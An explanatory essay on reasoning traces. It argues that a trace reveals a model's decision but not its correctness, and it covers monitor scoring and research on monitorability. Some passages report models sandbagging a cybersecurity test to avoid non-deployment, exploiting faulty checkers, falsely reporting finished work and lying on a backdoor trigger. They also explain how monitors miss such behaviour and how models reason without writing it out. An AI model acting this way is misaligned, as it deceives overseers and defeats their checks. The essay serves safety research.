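# Why a reasoning trace shows what an AI model decided but not whether the decision is correct

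## What is the difference between what a model decided and whether it is right?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text an AI model writes while it works towards an answer, before giving that answer. People and other AI models can usually tell from this text what the model decided, meaning the answer, verdict or action it settled on. Whether the decision is correct depends on the facts, and a reader who cannot check those facts independently cannot tell from the trace alone whether the model got them right.

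### Where traces come from and who reads them

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. An ordinary chat model starts its reply at once, while a reasoning model first writes out its working and then uses it to answer. This working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's guide for software developers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to the Claude models, the model usually restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail.

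Chat models wrote out similar reasoning when a user told them to think step by step, but developers now train models to do it. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and so makes the reasoning that led to them more likely next time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the effect as a search for the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. A trace can be useful in this way and still contain false statements.

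Developers have the fullest access to reasoning traces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are its evidence-based arguments that its systems are safe. Nobody can read tens of thousands of tokens for every request, so a second language model often reads them instead. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say it is common practice for a language model to review another system's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

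Users see much less. Anthropic never gives its customers the raw trace. It offers a summary written by a different model, and on its newer models it omits even that unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and supplies a summary only on request. Some models expose the full trace. In 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with three of these: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model.

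*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what a monitor might see by how close it is to the model's computation. Internal activations (the numbers inside the network) are closest, followed by the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that would have helped a reader judge how sure to be of the answer, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not measure it.

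### A car, an average and a half-life

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed over the whole trip? Suppose a model adds the two speeds in its trace, halves the sum to get 45 km/h, and gives that as its answer.

A reader who has never thought about average speed can report that decision, and so can a short program that picks out the last number on the page. But the answer is wrong. Average speed is total distance divided by total time. The car takes two hours to go out and one to return, so it covers 120 km in 3 hours, and its average speed is 40 km/h. The lower speed counts double because the car spends twice as long at it.

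The sums in the trace are correct, since thirty and sixty make ninety and half of ninety is 45. The mistake is using a plain average where the problem calls for one weighted by time. A reader can't find this mistake from the wording of the trace alone, and has to redo the problem or know the definition well enough to see that the model didn't apply it.

Suppose the same car is carrying a dose of fluorine-18, a radioactive tracer used in PET scans, and the question is how much of the dose remains when the car gets home. This time the model gets the three hours right in its trace. It then gives the half-life of fluorine-18 as 68 minutes, calculates (1/2)^(180/68) ≈ 0.16, and answers 16%. A reader with a calculator can confirm every operation, but 68 minutes is the half-life of gallium-68, another PET tracer. The half-life of fluorine-18 is about 110 minutes, so the right answer is (1/2)^(180/110)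 ≈ 0.32, twice what the model gave.

A radiographer might notice straight away that the half-life of 68 is wrong. A lay reader would have no reason to question it, even after rereading it slowly, because a sentence with the wrong half-life looks just like one with the right one. The lay reader could find the error by checking a table of isotopes, but that evidence would come from outside the trace, and the reader would first have to suspect that number out of all the others.

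Li and colleagues describe a real case of this in software security. A model examined code written in C, a programming language that marks the end of a piece of text with a "null" character. The model argued that stray null characters would make the function strlen undercount the text's length, so that the functions strcpy and strcat would copy more than the reserved memory could hold. A jury of three AI models unanimously accepted the analysis, even though it had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Two separate human reviews rejected it. All three functions stop at the same null character, so strcpy and strcat never copy more than strlen has counted. Everyone could see that the model had decided there was an exploitable flaw, but recognizing that it was wrong required knowing how the three functions behave.

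### Right answers, wrong answers and the working behind them

The mistakes so far have led to wrong answers, but a model can also reach a correct answer through unsound working. Working is sound if it contains no false step.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions. For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was correct and, independently, which numbered step contained the first false claim. Their counts appear below beside versions of the car problem.

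| Answer | Working | Car problem | Physics solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Sound | 120 km in 3 hours, so 40 km/h | 130 |
| Wrong | Unsound | (30 + 60) / 2, so 45 km/h | 83 |
| Right | Unsound | √(30 × 60) ≈ 42.4, "to the nearest ten" 40 km/h | 24 |
| Wrong | Sound | 120 km in 3 hours makes 40, but the model enters 45 as its answer | 0 |

The cell is empty because true premises and valid steps lead to true conclusions. A wrong answer can follow sound working only if an error occurs between the last step and the answer, or if the question itself contained a falsehood. Even the working in the table's example counts as sound only if we don't treat the final line as a step.

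Tests count a model's answer as correct when it agrees with a reference answer. Reference answers can be mistaken, so a model can also reason well and be marked wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues inspected closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. One question they discarded concerned Basquin's law, which engineers use to estimate how many cycles of load a material survives. The reference answer assumed a maximum of 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would lose the mark however well it reasoned.

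The 24 right answers with unsound working make up about 16% of all the right answers, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. Of the other 22, eight had errors that were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the end, seven had errors in side claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the conclusion.

One of these two questions asked, among other things, whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but gave the wrong reason. It said the amplitude falls, when in fact the frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question, about a theory with extra dimensions, asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them are equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but since both are below 14, the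 count was still right. A marker who looks only at final answers gives full credit in both cases.

Even for experts, it is also harder to establish whether the working is sound than whether the answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of the solutions and, independently, had AI models label all of them through debate. On the solutions labelled both ways, the labels agreed 95.6% of the time about whether the answer was correct, but only 79.3% of the time about whether the working contained any error.

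### Faithful, legible, correct

People discussing reasoning traces tend to confuse three questions: whether the trace is faithful (reflects the computation that produced the answer), whether it shows the decision, and whether the decision is correct.

The car problem shows that a trace's faithfulness doesn't determine whether the decision is right. If the model did get 45 by averaging the two speeds, its trace is faithful and shows the decision, but the decision is wrong. Suppose instead that the model remembered the answer, 40, from training and wrote out the distance and the time afterwards for show. That trace is unfaithful, but it still shows the decision, which is right.

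Each question also needs different evidence. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and this encoding helps to cause the output, so testing faithfulness requires a researcher to examine and intervene on those activations. To test whether a trace shows the decision, a researcher can ask someone to read the trace and say what the model decided, then compare that report with the model's answer. Testing whether the answer is correct only requires checking it against the relevant facts, such as the half-life of fluorine-18.

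The word "monitorability" makes it easier to confuse what a model decided with whether it is right. OpenAI defines it as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour, and says it depends on the monitor as well as the system. The definition doesn't specify which properties, so a claim that a model "is monitorable" is incomplete until someone names one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which set out the case for reading traces as a safety measure, focuses on one property, the intent to misbehave. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, as things that monitoring can detect.

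A monitor's success at catching cheating is weak evidence that it can catch mistakes. A model that plans to cheat on a task may well write the plan in its trace, because it needs the plan to carry out the cheating, and the monitor can then detect it. But a model that wrongly averages two speeds doesn't intend to make a mistake. Its trace can accurately include all of its reasoning and still contain the error, and the monitor won't find any sentence that reveals an intent to cheat.

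### Scoring a monitor

To measure how well a monitor catches mistakes, researchers give it traces with known labels and count. Take 100 traces, of which 20 contain a mistake and 80 are clean. Suppose a monitor flags 15 of the faulty ones and also, wrongly, 8 of the clean ones. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of faulty traces that it flags, 15/20 = 0.75. Its specificity is the share of clean traces that it passes, 72/80 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

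(0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825

Accuracy and recall can both give a useless monitor a high score. A monitor that passes all 100 of these traces is right about 80 of them but catches none of the 20 mistakes. A monitor that flags every trace catches all 20 mistakes and has a perfect recall of 1.0, but its user still has to check all 100. Balanced accuracy gives both monitors 0.5, the score expected from a coin toss, because the first has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, and the second has the reverse.

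Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how common mistakes are. If the same 20 faulty traces were mixed with 980 clean ones, the monitor from the example would still flag 15 of the faulty traces, but it would also flag 98 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would remain 0.825, even though most of its flags would be wrong.

Many monitors score each trace, say from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain a mistake, and someone has to choose the score at which a trace is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty trace scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If two faulty traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the 0.9 is higher than all three clean scores and the 0.4 is higher than two. The faulty trace therefore scores higher in five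 of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. A monitor that gives every trace the same score gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

Real monitors can come close to flagging everything. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight monitors without giving them the reference answer, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged 94.5% of all the physics solutions. It had the highest recall of the eight, 0.972, but its specificity was 0.078, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.525. Its AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than chance.

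## How well does a trace show what the model has decided?

A reader who has the whole trace can nearly always tell which answer the model settled on. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave models their own finished traces without the final answers and made the models answer immediately. The new answers matched the originals in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test. It is harder to tell from the text when the model settled on its answer and what influenced that choice.

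### Reading an unfinished trace

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested how early in a trace the model's final answer can be detected. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall of facts. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. At many points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer using three methods.

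One was an attention probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. It computes a weighted average of the activations for all the tokens so far and converts the result into a probability for each letter. It learns in training which tokens to weight most. Simpler probes that used a single token did little better than chance. The researchers trained the attention probe to predict the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, so it detects what the model has decided and not whether the decision is correct.

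In another method, forced answering, the researchers cut off the trace, told the same model to choose a letter immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. The model could draw on anything in its activations, including conclusions it had not yet written down.

The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text of the question and the trace so far. It named the letter the model had committed to, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet show one. Allowing "N/A" made the monitor less likely to solve the question itself.

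On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, and the probe and forced answering were somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the slopes of the accuracy curves. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises linearly from 0.90 at the start of a trace to 1.00 at the end, while the monitor's rises linearly from 0.30 to 1.00. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, so the gap is 0.60. The researchers smoothed the real curves, calculated the gap at every 5% of the trace and averaged the results.

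| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures measure the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace, so a monitor that trailed the probe by 20 points throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 means that each stretch of text improved the monitor's predictions about as much as the probe's, though the monitor may still have been less accurate. The contrast between the tests is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions is still about half its gap on the easy ones.

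### Why the text lags on easy questions

A model can often retrieve a fact while it processes the question, before it writes any reasoning. One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

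A hard question may require intermediate results that the model cannot work out in one go, so it has to write them down and build on them. The answer then appears in the text and in the activations at about the same time. This can happen on MMLU too. When R1 worked on a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option.

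Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. By the same reasoning, the stronger models of late 2026 may simply recall the answers to some GPQA questions that R1 had to work through, and the text would then lag behind the model's decision on those questions too.

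A model may keep writing after it has the answer because its training mostly rewards the final answer and gives it little reason to state that answer early. Boppana and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and says no more than the listener needs. Training encourages a model to stay relevant and mostly accurate, because both help it reach the right answer, but does little to encourage brevity or clarity.

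Much of this extra text has no effect on the result. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence halved the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

### How commitment grows along a trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used forced answering on five smaller open models. They cut each trace into tenths, gave the model progressively more of it, and recorded the probability of each answer. As the model saw more of its trace, it put more probability on the answer it would finally give, and its accuracy rose. On GPQA-Diamond, the five models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% without reasoning, and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the full trace.

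The improvement came from the traces' content about the particular question. A model's own trace raised its accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points. A trace of the same length from a different question changed accuracy by −18.4 to +3.0 points, and the model's own trace with its tokens shuffled raised it by at most 10.8 points.

But a model's growing commitment to an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose at similar rates for right and wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap in confidence between the two stayed about the same throughout the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, the gap shrank for most models. On 7% to 11% of the GPQA questions, the model would have answered correctly without reasoning but reached a wrong answer after reasoning.

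A wrong decision can also pass from one model to another through the text. Ballon and colleagues took unfinished GPQA traces that were heading for a wrong answer and gave them to a second, generally stronger model. After reading 80% of a trace, the second model was right 16.4% to 24.6% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 25.5% to 50.3% of the time if it could continue the reasoning first. It did better when it received only the first 20% of a trace, but part of that difference may arise because the questions a model still has wrong near the end are probably harder.

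Carlon and colleagues point out that forced answering measures which answer is available at a given point, not when the model decided. This limitation affects all of these results. A model forced to answer early may give a guess it would not otherwise have settled on. The method can also give misleading results on a finished trace. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B, one of Ballon's models, wrote a formatting command that pushed its forced answers towards option A, and its measured accuracy fell over the last tenth of the trace.

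### Reasoning after the answer has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique called the logit lens to look for commitment at each step of a trace, in nine open models on seven tests. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. The researchers treated the model as committed once the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

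In the most common type of mismatch, which made up 58.0% of about 168,000, the internal signal had stopped changing while the text continued. These steps seem to contribute little. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Three AI judges that saw only the text assigned 82% of the cases they inspected to a different category, so a monitor that reads the trace would have trouble recognising these steps.

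However, the study tracked the correct answer rather than the answer the model gave, so it would record no commitment if a model settled early on a wrong answer. The text check is also crude, because it counts the correct answer as having arrived even if the trace mentions it only as one option. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that models keep writing after settling on a right answer, but much weaker evidence about wrong ones.

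The study also found that reasoning tended to improve accuracy most in the settings where the text and the internal signal agreed least, with a correlation of −0.42. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, which found that the text keeps pace with the internal signal when a model needs its reasoning. Much of the correlation comes from a single planning test, ProsQA, on which agreement was as low as 4.4% for one model. On GPQA-Diamond, the test both studies used, agreement was between 69.5% and 81.2% for all nine models, which fits the earlier result better.

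### What influenced the decision

A trace may show which answer a model chose without showing why. OpenAI built the largest set of tests for this, with 13 evaluations covering 24 settings. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes three kinds of evaluation.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. The model might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least the 60-point increase, or 0.60/0.85 ≈ 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share. The real share may be higher. A model that follows the hint 80% of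 the time and otherwise guesses among four options would also pick D 85% of the time, but the hint would be responsible for 0.80/0.85 ≈ 94% of those answers. A monitor that flagged only 71% would then get full marks despite missing some of the answers the hint caused.

Process evaluations test whether the monitor can tell which method the model used. Experts list every known way to solve a problem. For a question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, they listed three, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. The monitor then looks for any of these in the trace. Guan and colleagues include only traces that end in the correct answer, because a model can choose a valid method and still make a multiplication error. The evaluation therefore uses an answer key to check correctness and the monitor only to identify the method.

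In outcome-property evaluations, researchers can establish what the model did without reading its trace. They might set a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the model's code passes the tests anyway, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating. The reliability of the "cheated" label depends on whether the task really is impossible to complete honestly.

Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying sensitivity by specificity. The monitor in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, would score 0.675, and a coin toss would score 0.25. Most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, but not perfectly, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that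 reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer also made monitoring easier, mainly when the monitor could read the new reasoning as well as the reply.

Results varied between tasks. Monitors did very poorly on Scruples, which asks a model to judge who is in the wrong in a real-life anecdote and tests whether it sides with the user. They also missed some cases in which a model falsely reported finishing a job after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie is simple enough to tell without written reasoning.

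### When the trace never mentions the hint

Researchers often use hints to test traces because they know exactly what they added to the prompt. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six types of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer, 87.8% of traces contained words related to the hint, but only 32.8% of final answers did. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the trace nor the final answer contained such words.

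Words related to the hint were missing entirely from 2.4% of the cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, compared with about 38% of those where it was a visual pattern. The models also differed in how often they used such words in their answers. GPT-OSS 120B used them in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, and a model can write "pattern" or "source" without referring to the hint, or refer to the hint in other words. A trace can also mention a hint that played no part in the decision. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint, including mistakes the model might have made without it. Young reports that changing how traces are classified can move the result by up to 30 percentage points, and cites an earlier Anthropic study in which reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25%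 of the time.

Li, Ma and colleagues, who also ran the study of security code, compared the model's answers with and without the hint. In one case, DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured an answer about trade routes, the model switched to that answer. It changed from a right answer to the hinted wrong one on 48 of 398 questions.

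The researchers then gave a monitor, GPT-5.4, 22 cases, and in half of them the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor saw the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, and it classified all 22 cases correctly. But anyone who knew the hinted and correct answers could do just as well without the trace by checking the final answer, because the model gave the hinted answer in all 11 changed cases and the correct answer in the other 11.

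The perfect score therefore shows that the monitor could recognise a changed decision, but is not evidence that the trace helped. About 73% of the traces in the selected set mentioned the professor, but the researchers could not establish whether those mentions reflected how the hint had affected the model internally. The comparison by Guan and colleagues is better evidence that traces help monitors, because the monitors they tested did much worse without traces.

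### What supporters of trace monitoring propose

None of this defeats the case for monitoring traces, because supporters propose monitoring as a way to spot an intent to misbehave, not as a test of truth. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that trace monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour, and they recommend using it alongside those methods. Guan and colleagues add that a trace can be useful without faithfully recording the model's computation, as long as a monitor can identify the relevant behaviour from it.

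A monitor often needs to know only what the model has decided. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The model wrote in its trace, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A monitor can report this as deliberate underperformance without knowing any cybersecurity. It can also tell that the answer is probably wrong, because the model was trying to answer incorrectly.

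Supporters also warned that monitoring models through their traces might not remain possible, and recent evidence supports their warning. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not make models noticeably harder to monitor, though it had examined only two training runs. By November 2026, OpenAI expected monitoring through traces to become harder as models grow more capable. One reason is that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

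The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion the following month in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the institute's mathematics tests. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

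## Why does the same trace not settle whether the answer is right?

A trace usually shows what the model decided, but a reader needs more than the trace to judge whether the decision is right. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference precisely in a mathematical framework.

### How much a trace can add

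The framework has four parts: the prompt X, the trace Z, the model's output O, and the property Y that a monitor is trying to detect. The model reads X, writes Z, and produces O from both. Y depends only on X and O. For example, whether a program cheats on its tests depends on the task and the program, not on how the model came to write it. Correctness likewise depends only on the question and the answer.

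Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also sees the trace. Both make the best possible use of what they see. The difference in their accuracy, δ, has a lower and an upper limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already has the prompt. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A trace that supplies 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and a trace that supplies none can't raise it. Above 0.5 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer restricts the possible gain.

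A monitor needs a lot of information from the trace to be highly accurate. Anwar and colleagues calculate that if the prompt leaves a yes-or-no property equally likely to be true or false, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

A trace can also help us predict a model's answer without helping us predict whether that answer is correct. Suppose we know a model will get the car's average speed wrong, but not whether it will answer 45 or 50 km/h. We can find out which from the trace, but we learn nothing new about correctness, since both answers are wrong.

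On most questions, though, the trace carries information about correctness in this technical sense. If a trace ends in 45, anyone who knows that the right answer is 40 can tell that the answer is wrong. The ideal monitor has the right answer by definition, but a real monitor may not.

### Two sources of error

A real monitor has to predict the output from the prompt and trace, and then judge whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the prediction error the information gap and the judgement error the elicitation error. They quantify both with KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The monitor's total error, ε, is at most the sum of the two, and its accuracy falls short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε).

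In one experiment that produced a clear information gap, they trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the fault. A monitor that saw only the reasoning would predict the wrong output because it would expect an honest answer.

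Anwar and colleagues wrote about properties such as cheating. The following application to decisions and correctness extends their framework and is not one of their results.

When the property Y is the decision itself, it is the same as the output, so there is nothing further to judge and the elicitation error is zero. Only the information gap remains, and it is small for a reader who has the whole trace and zero for one who also sees the answer.

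Now let Y be whether the answer is correct. The information gap is the same as before, but the monitor also has to approximate the answer key. If a monitor assigns probability p to the 45 km/h answer being wrong, which it is, its elicitation error on this answer is −ln p. The error is 0.11 nats for a monitor that is 90% sure the answer is wrong, 0.69 for one that considers right and wrong equally likely, and 2.30 for one that is 90% sure the answer is right. A monitor that finds a faulty trace convincing therefore does worse than one with no opinion. Reading the trace more closely reduces this error only if the monitor notices something that conflicts with what it already knows or can work out.

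Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in code. Another of their experiments is consistent with this. A model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned its reward if the translation compiled. It could cheat by writing a trivial statement that compiled. No easy and fully reliable test can show whether a translation is faithful.

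When the researchers also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor in the mathematics experiment and a similar one on coding, the monitor's accuracy rose and fell with how much information the traces carried about the outputs (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.93). In the Lean experiment, the correlation was −0.1. We would expect this if the monitor could predict the translations but not judge them. However, the researchers didn't measure the two errors separately, and the monitor was a small model with 7 billion parameters.

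### Models that check themselves

A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, because it can predict its outputs from the same probabilities that generate them, but its elicitation error remains. If it has learned that the half-life of fluorine-18 is 68 minutes, when the correct value is about 110, it will not detect the error when 68 appears in its trace.

Some mistakes don't come from false beliefs, and models can catch some of their own mistakes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for software bugs and then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation, as if the user had supplied it, the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in the reply after the one in which it wrote it, and to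 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

Ratings rose most for incorrect code, so the bias was strongest where the check mattered. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias, and giving it more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. A developer who wants a model to review its own work should therefore start a new conversation, which removes the bias but not any false beliefs that led to the mistake.

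### Why a trace helps at all

A reader with unlimited ability could judge whether an answer is correct from the question and answer alone. Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor given the output is at least as accurate as an ideal monitor given the trace instead. But in tests by Guan and colleagues, real monitors did much better with traces than with only actions and answers.

Anwar and colleagues explain this with the idea of usable information, which is the information that a given class of readers can extract. Working something out can make existing information usable, although it cannot create new information in the ordinary sense.

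Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is prime, and a model answers that it is not. The question and answer already determine that the model is right, but a reader who tries the primes in order by hand has to test 23 of them to find one that divides 8,051. If the trace contains the line 83 × 97 = 8,051, the reader needs only one multiplication. The trace makes the answer easier to check only because the reader can multiply. The line giving the half-life of fluorine-18 does not make checking easier for a lay reader.

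This argument applies to whether the answer is correct, not to whether the working is sound. Soundness is a property of the trace, so even a reader with unlimited ability would need the trace to judge it. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a model may reach a correct answer through memory, a lucky guess or errors that cancel out, and that a monitor that could check only conclusions would pass all of these answers.

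### When the model has signs that it is wrong

A reader's options for dealing with a wrong answer depend on where the evidence of the mistake is. The model may have signs that the answer is wrong, or a competent reader may be able to see a false step in the trace. In other cases, the error is in a premise that nothing in the trace supports, or in reasoning the model never wrote down.

If the model writes in its trace that it is choosing a wrong answer on purpose, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, any reader can act on that. If the trace contains no such statement, researchers need another way to establish what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell in general whether a model believes something. It accepts as one sign of belief that the model predicts its training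 text well when doing so requires having absorbed the fact in question.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, identify beliefs from behaviour. They first give a model a reason to lie about a fact, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and count a consistent answer as its belief. The model is dishonest if its statement contradicts its belief, and inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. For the half-life of fluorine-18, which is about 110 minutes, the possibilities are:

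| Model believes | Model states | Honest | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 minutes | 110 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| 110 minutes | 68 minutes | No | No |
| 68 minutes | 68 minutes | Yes | No |
| 68 minutes | 110 minutes | No | Yes |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

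*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) looked for signs of lying in a model's activations. It trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared, and then to answer wrongly. It trained another copy only on the wrong answers, so that this copy had no correct ones to conflict with them. It then measured how much of the activation pattern was left after its eight strongest directions were removed. The score was 0.165 when the first copy lied, but 0.077 when the second gave the same wrong answers, about the same as the 0.076 when the first answered correctly.

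By this measure, a model that was sincerely wrong looked almost the same as one that was right. The method might expose a lie about the half-life but would miss an honest mistake. The tests used small models and simple facts. In one model, made-up answers also raised the score, so the score may partly reflect uncertainty.

### What the model knows and what is true

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to a human. After some of these sequences, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, so the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage, the system must in some sense "know"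 about the tampering.

The developers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state. They would train it on simple scenes in which humans can tell what happened. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the information in that state into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only in scenes that would fool a person.

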